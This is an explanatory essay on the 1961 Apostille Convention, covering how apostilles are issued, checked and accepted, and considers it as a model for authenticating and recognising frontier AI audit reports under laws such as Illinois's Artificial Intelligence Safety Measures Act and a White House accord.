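# The Apostille Convention as a model for mutual recognition of frontier AI audit certificates

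## What apostilles, AI audits and mutual recognition are

The Apostille Convention is a 1961 treaty that makes it easier to use official papers from one country in another. An authority in the issuing country attaches one standard certificate, the apostille, which the other member countries accept as proof that the paper is genuine. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, produced the treaty. According to HCCH's *Apostille Handbook* (2023), the treaty has more than 120 member countries, which issue tens of millions of apostilles a year for marriages, adoptions, university applications, foreign investments and lawsuits.

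An audit report on a leading AI developer is also a signed document that somebody may want to use abroad. The comparison with apostilled documents is an analogy, since nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the apostille to AI audits.

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Suppose that an auditor in Chicago signs such a report in the spring of 2028, and the developer sends it to a Swiss health regulator that must decide whether hospitals may use the developer's newest model. The regulator has never dealt with the audit firm and has no specimen of its signature. It did not write the rules the firm applied, and it cannot see the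 confidential records behind the findings. It could order a new audit, accept the report as it stands, or rely on the report to some degree and check the rest itself.

### Legalisation and the certificate that replaced it

Within one country, an official document generally needs no separate proof of its origin. Lawyers express this in the maxim *acta probant sese ipsa* (documents prove themselves). The *Explanatory Report* (Loussouarn, 1961), the official commentary on the Convention, explains that the maxim works at home because people know their own institutions and read their own official language. The maxim fails abroad. A judge in Athens who receives a record from a court in Vienna cannot tell on sight whether the seal is real.

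States dealt with this through legalisation, a chain of certifications in which each official vouches for the one before. Officials in the receiving state will trust their own embassy or consulate, but HCCH points out that embassies do not keep sample signatures for every authority in the host country. So one or more local authorities certify the original signature first, and the embassy or consulate then certifies theirs. The receiving state's foreign ministry may also want to certify the embassy's signature. Each certification takes time and usually costs money.

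Work on a replacement began in the early 1950s. The United Kingdom had made a broader proposal to the Council of Europe, which passed the part on legalisation to the HCCH. Delegates discussed it in 1956, a special commission wrote a preliminary draft in 1959, and the HCCH approved the final text on 26 October 1960. Austria, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Yugoslavia signed on 5 October 1961, and the Convention entered into force in January 1965. More than two-thirds of the states that had joined by October 2021 had done so in the previous thirty years.

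The drafters replaced legalisation with a single numbered certificate, issued by an authority in the state that the document comes from (the state of origin). The certificate is entered in a public register, so a recipient who doubts it need only ask whether the entry exists. A simpler option was a treaty rule that foreign public documents, meaning those executed by somebody acting in an official capacity, count as genuine. Loussouarn explains that the drafters did not choose it because they wanted to keep the evidence of origin that legalisation, though slow, had supplied. Under the simpler rule, anyone who suspected a forgery would have had to make enquiries abroad to prove it.

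Much the same reasoning applies to AI audits. The Swiss regulator could guard against forged Illinois audit reports by consulting a register accessible from Bern, but it would have no defence if a treaty merely required it to presume every report genuine.

### What a frontier AI audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of a frontier AI audit. An outside party verifies specific claims, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information", such as model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the set of qualifying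 systems changes every few months.

Auditors need non-public access because a developer knows its own systems but has a stake in the result, while most outsiders have no stake but cannot see enough to judge. An audit is meant to combine the developer's knowledge with an outsider's independence. It also covers the company itself, including models used only internally, data security and how the company makes safety decisions, because a model can do well in tests even if the company protects it poorly.

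Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and concluded that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The closest approaches included a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Brundage and colleagues counted this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Governments have since created demand for more audits through the Illinois mandate and a White House agreement with six developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX). The developers agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is still largely unclear how deep these audits will go, and they could fall well short of the full definition.

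People often use "audit" loosely for three other things.

A *model evaluation* measures what a model does, for example how often it completes a simulated cyberattack. Developers run evaluations on their own models, and outsiders can run them through a public interface. An audit may draw on dozens of evaluations, but it must also establish whether the developer's claims and practices hold up. These terms are not used consistently. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" to cover outside evaluation, auditing and verification. The Swiss regulator would therefore do better to read what the Chicago firm did than to rely on the title of its report.

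The term *certification* comes from the older vocabulary of conformity assessment, which means showing that an object meets stated requirements. *AI Certification*, which Kuch and Kirmes wrote from the standpoint of the German accreditation body where they both work, describes certification as the kind of conformity assessment that only an accredited, independent body may perform. It requires a written scheme that lists the requirements. A frontier AI audit can end in a certificate or in a list of weaknesses with no pass-or-fail verdict. The international standards also use "audit" for a single step within certification, the examination of an organisation's management system.

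*Accreditation*, one level up, attests that the certifier or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, shows the separate roles of standard-setter, certifier and accreditor. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO and IEC wrote the standard but do not inspect companies. Private certification bodies audit the companies and award the certificates, and national accreditation services check the certification bodies. In January 2026, for example, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution. A company can be certified without any outsider measuring what its most capable model can do. Kuch and Kirmes nonetheless call such certificates the only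 trust anchor available for complex, opaque AI systems, because science has not yet supplied agreed ways to test the systems directly. The evidence from frontier auditing does not support so strong a claim, since auditors with access to model internals and company records can check much that a management certificate leaves out. But it is a fair warning that direct tests still depend heavily on the tester's judgement.

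### Three questions for the receiving state

Whatever the certificate, an official in the state of destination (the state where somebody presents it) has three things to find out:

- Is it genuine? Does the document really come from the person or body that it names?
- Was the issuer competent and independent?
- Is the finding sound, and is it relevant to the rules that apply here?

An apostille certifies that the signature on a document is authentic, and the seal too if there is one. The Convention does not cover documents that people sign in a private capacity, so a private firm's audit report would first need an official certificate, such as a notary's confirmation of the auditor's signature. The Convention does cover such certificates, so the apostille would certify the notary's signature.

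An apostille establishes very little about the issuer. It certifies the "capacity" in which the signer acted, meaning the office they held, which Loussouarn insists is distinct from competence. The drafters could have gone further. In Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Ireland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, legalisation could also certify that the official had the legal power to issue the document, and in some cases that the document was valid under local law. The drafters judged that these practices differed too much from state to state and kept only the core common to all. Even the fuller check would have been of modest use to the Swiss regulator, which wants to know whether the Chicago firm can test a model for dangerous capabilities and whether it depends on the developer's fees. When the firm's certificate goes through a notary, the apostille confirms the notary's office rather than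 the auditor's.

The regulator also cannot yet look up the answer in one place. California has passed laws for a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry law bars unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, while Virginia has so far only told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. Two reports from the same country may therefore come from auditors who passed very different entry checks, or none.

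An apostille does not certify a document's content. In HCCH's example of a birth certificate, it certifies the signature, the signer's capacity and any seal, but not whether the name and date of birth are right. The drafters faced the problem of content once, with customs papers such as certificates of origin and import licences. They left these out of the Convention partly because most states already exempted them from legalisation, and partly because states that did want a formality wanted the content authenticated, which implied that an authority had made a physical check. An AI audit resembles these customs papers more than a birth certificate, because its reader wants to know about the AI system itself.

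An honest and expert auditor can still be wrong. CDT describes it as "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend. An accurate audit may also leave out what a particular regulator needs to know. The Illinois Act, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, centres on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. A hospital regulator would want to know how often the model gives wrong medical advice, and a flawless audit of compliance with the Act might not cover that.

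### Recognising a document, a result or a rule

When officials speak of "recognising" a foreign audit, they may mean any of three acts, and each commits the state to something different.

*Authentication* is recognition of the document. The Swiss regulator accepts only that the report comes from the Chicago firm. Under the Convention, the state of destination decides whether a foreign document is admissible and how much it proves, so the regulator could accept the apostille as valid and still give the report no weight.

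Under *mutual recognition*, parties agree to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments. If the Chicago firm had audited the developer against requirements that Switzerland had set, or that both countries shared, the regulator would under such an agreement treat the result as if a Swiss body had produced it. Kuch and Kirmes explain that companies then need not pay for the same assessment again in every market. Mutual recognition requires bodies in different countries to work in comparable and reproducible ways, and AI assessment is less developed in this respect. For instance, there is no agreed threshold at which a model counts as robust, nor a standard procedure for testing robustness.

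Other fields handle this kind of recognition through networks of national accreditation bodies that accept one another's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which grades national AI governance, puts membership of such a network first among its criteria for mutual recognition of certification. But membership is weak evidence that a country could accept a foreign AI audit now because, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes, the networks still have to be extended to AI.

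*Equivalence* concerns the rules themselves. Switzerland would have to find that complying with Illinois law achieves the aims of Swiss law, even though the two texts differ. An audit against the Illinois rules would then be enough in Switzerland. Equivalence requires more of a state than mutual recognition does, because the state stops insisting on its own requirements. The term can be confusing because accreditation specialists also call the *results* of two assessment bodies equivalent. That is mutual recognition, and it leaves each country's rules in force.

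A state can grant one of these without the others. Switzerland might accept every apostille from Illinois but reject all its audits. Or it might declare the Illinois rules equivalent to its own but, with no way to authenticate audit reports, admit a model based on a forged one.

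## How an apostille is issued, checked and accepted

Suppose a man born in Leeds wants to marry in Mexico City, and the registry office there asks for his birth certificate with proof that it is genuine. The United Kingdom and Mexico are both parties to the Apostille Convention, so he needs a single apostille from a British authority and does not have to go through a Mexican consulate.

Each party must designate at least one Competent Authority, a body or official that issues apostilles, and notify the Dutch foreign ministry, which administers the treaty. Governments organised this differently from the start. According to the notes in the United Nations' official printed text, *Convention abolishing the requirement of legalisation for foreign public documents* (1965), France gave the job to court presidents and judges around the country, while the United Kingdom named only the Foreign Secretary.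 A man who needs an apostille for his UK birth certificate therefore sends it to the Foreign Secretary's office.

### Issuing the certificate

Anyone who signed or holds a document can apply for an apostille. According to HCCH's handbook, applicants need not give a reason and may use an agent. Some firms act as agents for a fee.

The authority has to establish that the birth certificate comes from the registrar whose name is on it. The traditional method is to keep a database of sample signatures, seals and stamps from the officials whose documents the authority handles. A clerk finds the Leeds registrar's specimen and compares it by eye with the certificate. If the registrar is new and has no entry yet, the clerk can contact the register office and then add the specimen. If the certificate is very old, the office that issued it, or its successor, may still be able to confirm the signature.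 If nobody can confirm it, the authority should refuse the application, and the man may need a newly issued certificate. The clerk does not need to check the certificate's content, because the apostille does not cover it.

The apostille follows a model in the treaty's annex, a square with sides of at least nine centimetres and ten numbered items. The clerk might complete it like this:

| No. | Printed term | Entry for the Leeds birth certificate |
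|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country | United Kingdom |
| 2 | has been signed by | The registrar's name |
| 3 | acting in the capacity of | Registrar |
| 4 | bears the seal/stamp of | The register office in Leeds |
| 5 | at | London |
| 6 | the | The date of the apostille |
| 7 | by | The Foreign Secretary, the issuing officer's name, or both |
| 8 | No. | The apostille's own number |
| 9 | Seal/stamp | The seal of the Foreign Secretary's office |
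| 10 | Signature | The issuing officer's signature |

The title must be in French, "Apostille (Convention de La Haye du 5 octobre 1961)". The authority may print and complete the items in English, French or its own official language, and many forms use two or three languages. The items are numbered the same way on every form, so a Mexican clerk who reads no Georgian can still find the number of a Georgian apostille at item 8 and its date at item 6.

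None of the ten items identifies the birth certificate. The form has no space for the name of the person born, the type of document or the date the registrar signed it. If a fraudster copied the registrar's signature onto a forged certificate in another person's name and moved the apostille to it, the apostille's wording would not need to change. The apostille's physical attachment to the document is therefore very important, and a detached apostille is invalid. The authority puts the apostille directly on the document or on an *allonge*, a slip of paper fixed to the document. Each authority chooses its own method of attachment, but HCCH advises using one that shows any tampering.

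The authority's last task is to enter the apostille in its register. The register is separate from the database of sample signatures. Clerks use the database before they issue an apostille, while recipients rely on the register afterwards. Article 7 of the Convention requires the register to show the apostille's number and date and the name and capacity of the person who signed the document. (For an unsigned document, it shows the authority that applied the seal.)

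Recipients could use a register with only these entries to detect an invented apostille, but they might miss a genuine one that somebody had moved to another document, because its details would still match. Some authorities therefore store an image of the apostille, the document or both for recipients to compare. HCCH encourages authorities to include at least a basic description or an image, as far as privacy law allows.

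Authorities should keep register entries for as long as possible because an apostille never expires. They can revoke an apostille if they discover an error or fraud. A revoked paper apostille would look no different, so a recipient would probably learn of the revocation only by checking with the authority.

Most authorities charge for issuing an apostille. The Convention sets no fee, but its negotiators agreed that the cost should be reasonable. Loussouarn comments that the Convention would lose much of its usefulness if an apostille cost more than the legalisation it replaced.

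### Why one certificate is enough

Under Article 3 of the Convention, the apostille is the "only formality that may be required" to certify the signature, the signer's capacity and any seal. Loussouarn stresses that this wording sets a maximum. Mexico, for example, may waive all formalities, but it may not require a stamp from its own foreign ministry in addition to the apostille. A state also may not require an apostille where its own law or practice, or an agreement with other states, has already removed the requirement. The European Union, for instance, has abolished apostilles for certain public documents exchanged between its member states.

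The preliminary draft of 1959 contained a more complicated rule, which would have exempted some documents, such as those from courts, and required a certificate for notarial and administrative documents. Supporters of this rule pointed out that many states already accepted foreign court documents without legalisation, so a universal certificate would be stricter than their existing practice. The drafters dropped the rule in 1960 because the same kind of authority could be judicial in one country and administrative in another. They also noted that many countries were creating specialised courts that few people abroad had heard of. A uniform certificate removed the need to classify documents, and Article 3 met the objection by preserving existing exemptions.

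Article 5 exempts the signature, seal and stamp on the apostille from all certification. Without this rule, officials abroad could demand proof that the apostille itself was genuine, and one certificate would not be enough. Loussouarn wrote that requiring such proof would have been "ridiculous".

The drafters did not settle how much weight an apostille carries as evidence. They considered treating it as authentic until someone proved it forged in a special court procedure, but some member countries had no such procedure. They also considered specifying which country's law would decide the question, but this proved difficult because French courts looked to the law of the place where a document was drawn up, and Austrian courts to the law of the place where it was presented. Because the Convention doesn't specify a law, a Mexican court, for example, would apply whichever law its own rules on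 cross-border cases pointed to.

Since nobody certifies the apostille, recipients need another way to detect a false one. The drafters discussed an international office that would hold the signatures of every official authorised to issue apostilles, and then a similar office in each country. They rejected both as too cumbersome, and doubted that the international collection could be kept up to date. They chose a register at each issuing authority instead, which was much simpler. Loussouarn supports this choice by citing Germany's bilateral treaties with Switzerland, Denmark and Austria, under which no need to verify a foreign document had arisen in thirty years. He treats this as a sign that the risk was small, but it is weak evidence because forgeries can also go unnoticed when nobody checks.

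The drafters worried that banks in particular would go on demanding consular legalisation out of habit or excessive caution. Article 9 therefore requires each state to take the steps needed to stop its own diplomats and consuls from legalising documents that the Convention exempts. A bank in Mexico City might still ask for a consular stamp on a British document, but the Mexican consulate in London should not provide one.

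These rules still allow the registry office in Mexico City to check the apostille against the British register, and the authority in London must answer. Article 7 gives this right to any interested person, who need not justify the interest. Loussouarn saw little danger of snooping, since only someone with access to the document would know which entries to ask about. But the registry office may not require a further certificate before accepting the apostille, and it should not wait for the British authority to confirm its procedures.

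### Accepting or rejecting an apostille

The Convention does not list any grounds for rejection. HCCH's handbook does, although its guidance does not bind the parties. It advises officials to accept apostilles routinely unless there is a serious defect, and to contact the issuing authority about any doubts before they reject one. On this guidance the Mexican registry office could reject an apostille for the following reasons:

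- It comes from a state that is not a party, in which case the office *must* reject it. The duty to accept is also absent if one of the two states has objected to the other's joining.
- The document comes from a country other than the one that issued the apostille.
- The issuer is not a Competent Authority, or is not competent for this kind of document.
- The ten numbered items are missing.
- The apostille has come away from the document.
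- Somebody has forged or altered the apostille.

These are not valid reasons:

- Mexican law would not treat the document as a public one. The law of the state of origin decides this.
- The apostille has an unusual size, shape or design, but is still recognisable.
- It has additional text outside the area of the ten items.
- It is electronic.
- The authority attached it by a method that Mexican authorities do not use.
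- It has no translation.
- It is old.
- A consulate has also legalised the document, for example because the holder needs it in a country outside the Convention.
- Nobody has legalised or further certified the apostille.
- The state of origin issued it before the Convention took effect in the state of destination.

These rules protect the apostille, not the document it accompanies. Mexican law could, for instance, require that a birth certificate be issued within the last six months or come with a Spanish translation. The registry office would then have to accept an old apostille in English but could refuse the birth certificate, and the man would still have to postpone his wedding.

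### How the system grows

The Convention had 130 parties in August 2026, according to HCCH's website. Each can send documents to the 129 others, which makes 130 × 129 = 16,770 ordered pairs of states. Legalisation would require a separate link for every pair, usually a consulate that knows some local officials' signatures, whereas under the Convention each state needs to know only its own officials' signatures. Mexico, for example, does not need a specimen signature from the Leeds registrar, or even from the Foreign Secretary's office.

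In general, *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs but need only *n* national collections of signatures, though a country with several Competent Authorities may divide its collection among them. One more state joining today would add 260 pairs and one collection. The existing parties would have almost nothing new to learn, because their officials already recognise the standard form and HCCH's website lists each party's Competent Authorities.

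The number of apostilles issued each year is uncertain. HCCH's website now puts it at several million, well below the tens of millions given in the handbook. No central office records apostilles, so any total depends on the counts that individual authorities choose to keep. Even the lower figure would make the Convention one of the most heavily used treaties of its kind.

The savings depend on each state's willingness to trust the authorities of all the others. Article 12 gives existing parties one opportunity to withhold this trust, by objecting within six months after the Dutch foreign ministry notifies them that a new state has acceded. The Convention takes effect for the new party sixty days after those six months end, but not between it and any state that objected. Algeria, for instance, acceded in November 2025. Germany, Austria and Greece objected the following spring, and in July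 2026 the Convention took effect between Algeria and the remaining parties. Documents sent between Algeria and Germany may therefore still need legalisation.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention abolishing the requirement of legalisation for foreign public documents* listed 81 objections still in place in July 2026. Each blocks apostilles in both directions, so they remove 162 of the 16,770 ordered pairs, or about 1%. Germany made 18 of the 81 objections.

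States do not have to explain an objection, and most notices contain a single formal sentence. The notices about Kosovo, which has 25 objections in place, are the exception. Most of these objections come from states that do not recognise Kosovo as a state. Austria and Germany accepted that Kosovo had the right to join but objected because of the poor quality of its document system, a reason much closer to the Convention's purpose. Germany added that it would consider withdrawing its objection if the system improved.

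States gave other reasons for some objections they have since withdrawn. Hungary objected to Azerbaijan in December 2004, citing the duty to designate Competent Authorities, and withdrew ten weeks later after Azerbaijan named them. The United States objected to Liberia in 1995 because it doubted that officials throughout Liberia would recognise American apostilles, and did not withdraw until 2015. So a state may object because it distrusts the documents it would receive or expects the new party to reject its own.

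A late objection has no effect. If a party's document offices became corrupt ten years after it joined, the other parties could raise the matter with its government and reject individual apostilles they found to be forged, but Article 12 would not let them suspend the Convention with that state alone. Article 14 allows a state to leave the Convention at the end of a five-year period, with six months' notice, but it would then lose the benefits with every other party. The deadline gives states a reason to be cautious when a new state joins, even though they can withdraw an objection at any time.

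### Electronic apostilles and registers

HCCH launched its electronic Apostille Programme in 2006. It has two parts, which states can adopt separately. An *e-Apostille* is an apostille in electronic form with a digital signature. An *e-Register* is an online register where recipients can check both paper and electronic apostilles without writing to an official.

Digital signatures make the first check easier. If the Leeds registrar signed electronically, software could verify the signature through a digital certificate, which links it to a particular person or authority. The clerk in London would not need to compare handwriting, but might still have to confirm that the registrar had the power to issue birth certificates. Some states also attach e-Apostilles to scans of paper documents, provided that their own law treats the scan as a public document. A scan carries no digital signature from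 the original signer, so the authority usually still has to compare the handwritten signature with its database.

The authority can send the applicant one file containing the document and its e-Apostille, or it can store the file and provide a link. HCCH recommends telling users to keep the file in electronic form, because printing it loses the digital signature. Apostilles do not expire, but the digital certificates used to sign e-Apostilles do. An e-Apostille remains valid if its certificate was valid on the day of issue, so authorities need a way to prove many years later that it was.

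A recipient typically looks up an apostille in an e-Register by entering its number and date or scanning a QR code. HCCH advises authorities to avoid consecutive numbers, because people could guess the next number and look up apostilles they never received. If an authority does number them consecutively, it should require an additional code.

People seem to check apostilles much more often when the register is online. In a questionnaire that HCCH sent to the parties in 2021, 35% of those that responded said that people checked their register fewer than ten times a year, if at all. The parties that kept statistics on their e-Registers reported hundreds, thousands or millions of visits a year. The comparison is rough, because these are totals rather than rates per apostille, and countries that issue many apostilles have more reason to put their registers online. But differences in volume are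 unlikely to explain why some registers had almost no enquiries. Article 7 gives recipients little practical protection if they have to write to a foreign office and wait for a reply.

By January 2026, 59 of the 129 parties at the time had adopted at least one part of the programme, and 42 had adopted both, according to HCCH's *1961 Apostille Convention* (2026). Among the nine parties that reported new steps in 2025, France, Bangladesh, Mongolia and Panama introduced both parts, and Mexico began to issue e-Apostilles. These figures can overstate access within a country. The United States was also among the nine, but its new e-Register covered only Nevada.

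A state may not refuse an e-Apostille merely because it is electronic, but it may refuse the electronic document that comes with it if its own law requires paper. At an online HCCH meeting in May 2025, one delegate said their state had trouble getting its electronic documents accepted abroad. The delegate suggested, among other things, that HCCH publish which parties can accept electronic documents, and that states combine paper and electronic methods. When delegates met again in December, they could not yet say whether the cause was mainly national law, poor implementation, misunderstanding or a lack of training. They also did not know how many countries were affected. HCCH proposed another questionnaire to find out.

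### Compliance without enforcement

HCCH's secretariat has neither the mandate nor the power to police the Convention, and no other institution does so. If two states disagree about a rule, the secretariat can contact their officials and suggest a solution. Experts from the member states meet every few years to review how the treaty works, and their non-binding recommendations have helped make practice more uniform. Penalties for fraud exist only where national law provides them. HCCH's examples of abuse include issuing apostilles without authority and using a real apostille to make a fake degree from a "diploma mill" look credible.

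States sometimes break or strain the rules. At their 2021 meeting, the experts firmly rejected the practice of requiring apostilles to be legalised, which would bring back the chain that the Convention abolished. They also encouraged any authority asked to confirm its procedures to settle the matter directly with the other state.

A more common problem is that some states require a professional or regional body to certify a document before the apostille is issued, usually because their Competent Authority cannot verify the signatures of all the officials whose documents it handles. If the United Kingdom worked this way, the man from Leeds might need a regional office to certify the registrar's signature before he could apply in London. The Convention does not forbid this, because the drafters chose not to interfere in how a state treats its own documents before they go abroad. But the extra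 certificate can leave a recipient unsure whether the apostille relates to the birth certificate or to the intermediate certification. HCCH encourages states to drop such requirements as far as possible but cannot compel them to.

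## Obtaining an apostille for an AI audit today

A developer can get an apostille for an audit report only if the report, or a certificate attached to it, is a public document. The law of the state of origin determines which documents are public. If a developer sends an American report to a Swiss regulator, for example, the regulator's view of whether it is a public document makes no difference at this stage.

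### Which documents are public

A document is public if an authority, or a person acting in an official capacity, executed it. Article 1 of the Convention lists four categories that every party must treat as public:

- documents from courts, tribunals and their officials, such as prosecutors and process-servers
- administrative documents, such as licences, patents and extracts from official registers
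- notarial acts, in which a notary draws up or records an agreement or a fact
- official certificates on private documents, such as a notary's confirmation of a signature or an official record that a document existed on a certain date

The Convention's list of public documents is not exhaustive. HCCH advises authorities to read "public document" broadly, so that as many documents as possible can benefit from the Convention. The drafters also considered the term "official document" but chose "public document" because it was broader.

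Whether a document is public depends on the role in which its signatory signs. People generally act privately when they sign in their own name alone or for a private body, as a company director does. A private document does not become public solely because the law of the state of origin prescribes its form and content. Illinois has detailed rules on what an AI audit report must contain, but under this principle those rules alone do not make the report public.

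Countries differ on which work counts as official and which as private. A university diploma is a public document in some countries, because of the university's status, and a private one in others. Some countries treat lawyers, doctors or sworn translators as acting officially when they sign certain papers. A state could presumably do the same for licensed AI auditors. The apostille would then show the auditor's own name and office, and other parties to the Convention could not reject it on the ground that their law treats auditors as private. No state appears to have done so.

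A private document needs a certificate from a notary or another official before it can receive an apostille, and the Competent Authority does not have to assess the document itself. HCCH acknowledges that people have obtained apostilles for fake academic credentials this way, because nothing in the Convention prevents an apostille if the notary's certificate is valid. HCCH suggests precautions outside the apostille process, such as requiring a copy of the diploma directly from the university. A regulator that receives an apostilled audit report could likewise ask the audit firm for its own copy.

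The notarized document can be foreign if the law where the notary works allows it. A firm in Singapore could write an audit report and send its lead auditor to sign it before a notary in Los Angeles. The apostille would list the United States as the country, even though none of the audit took place there.

### The exclusion for trade papers

Article 1 excludes "administrative documents dealing directly with commercial or customs operations". This exclusion has little effect on audits, even though an audit of a commercial AI product might seem to fall under it.

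The drafters excluded trade papers partly because most states already exempted them from legalisation. They wanted to keep the exclusion narrow, so they included the words "administrative" and "directly". A private firm's report is not administrative, so the exclusion cannot apply to it. The exclusion also does not apply to the notary's certificate, which belongs to a separate category. Even a patent is outside the exclusion. It is administrative and can be vital to international business, but it does not deal *directly* with commercial operations.

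The exclusion could matter if a government started issuing its own safety certificates for AI models that companies sell abroad. The nearest precedents favour an apostille. Most of today's parties took no part in the negotiations, and some do require legalisation for trade papers. A number of parties therefore issue apostilles for export licences, certificates of origin, and health and safety certificates. The experts who review the treaty accept this practice and want states to read the exclusion "extremely narrowly".

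HCCH's practical test is whether a category of document needed legalisation before the Convention took effect in the state of origin. The test works poorly for new kinds of document, and nobody has ever legalised a government certificate for an AI model. But HCCH encourages recipients to accept apostilles on documents that the exclusion would otherwise cover, so an apostille on such a certificate would probably be accepted.

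### The documents that exist in December 2026

Most AI audit documents that now exist, or that laws and agreements provide for, come from private bodies:

| Document | Who signs it | Does a law require it? | Route to an apostille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report under the White House accord | A private firm | No | Notary |
| Risk reports under California and New York law | The developer | Yes, but not an audit | Notary, or a state official's certificate of filing |
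| Audit report under Illinois law | A private lead auditor | Yes, from 2028 | Notary, or a state official's certificate of filing |
| External evaluation under the EU code of practice | Usually a private evaluator | No, the code is voluntary | Notary |
| Report by the UK AI Security Institute | A government body, usually without a signature | No | Direct, if an official signs a copy |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body, usually private | No | Notary |

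None of these documents needs an apostille for use within the United States. The United States is a single party to the Convention, and an apostille has no effect in the country where it was issued, so a firm in Chicago can send its report to an official in Sacramento without one.

### Auditors under the White House accord

President Trump and executives of the six developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each developer monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. A board committee receives reports from everyone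 involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

At first the accord had no dates either. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, which Stan sets out:

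- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may have to leave open what the auditors will measure the controls against.

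It is unclear what the auditors will assess. Under the accord, as Mascellino reports it, they assess whether the company's controls are working. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could find that every control operates as the company designed it and still have no opinion on whether the model is safe. A foreign regulator would need to know which of the two the auditor had assessed.

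The companies choose and hire their outside auditors, so an audit report would normally be a private document and would need a notary before it could receive an apostille. The Swiss regulator may have more trouble getting the report than getting it authenticated. Under the accord the external auditor reports to the board committee, and the published descriptions mention no duty to give the report to the public or to any government. The regulator would have to ask the developer for a copy, and the developer could refuse. In early December 2026 there was probably no finished report to ask for, since some companies may still have been choosing an audit firm.

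### Audits and filings under US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three very similar except for the audit provisions in Illinois's law. All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send state officials risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

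Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach of California's SB 53, under which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. The state also gives government bodies powers to verify what the companies claim. Ziosi adds that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". For now, a developer in either state can send abroad only its own account of its practices. A company officer who signs that account acts in a private capacity. If a state official certified that the developer had filed it, the certificate would be a public document, but it would prove only that the account was filed.

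#### What the Illinois audit will produce

Illinois goes further with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Failing to have the audit done carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

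The auditor's report must contain, among other things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit"

This is the closest thing in US law to a signed audit certificate for frontier AI, but the audit duty does not begin until 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. DLA Piper says the rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Act's text also postpones the duty to write and follow a framework until 1 January 2028. An auditor who began work early in 2028 would therefore have only a few weeks of compliance to examine.

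From January 2027, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement with Illinois's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed. An official extract from the list would be a public document, and a developer could probably get an apostille for it directly. The extract would show a Swiss reader that the company had registered, but would include nothing about the safety of its models.

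#### Whether the Illinois auditor acts officially

The Act treats the auditor as a third party that the developer hires and pays, and gives it no public office. The lead auditor's certification of the results might still look like an official function, because a statute requires it. The auditor's private status was controversial while the bill was in committee. According to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained on 13 May 2026 that the bill would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Legislators amended the bill to clarify who may conduct audits, but on 20 May a representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that Illinois would be handing the task to "private actors".

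The amendments affect the report's quality but not the apostille. A notary would certify the neighbour's signature as readily as an expert's, and the two apostilles would look the same.

#### Which version of the report to certify

Redaction causes a practical difficulty. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer decides what to remove, within the Act's limits for trade secrets, security and legal duties. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

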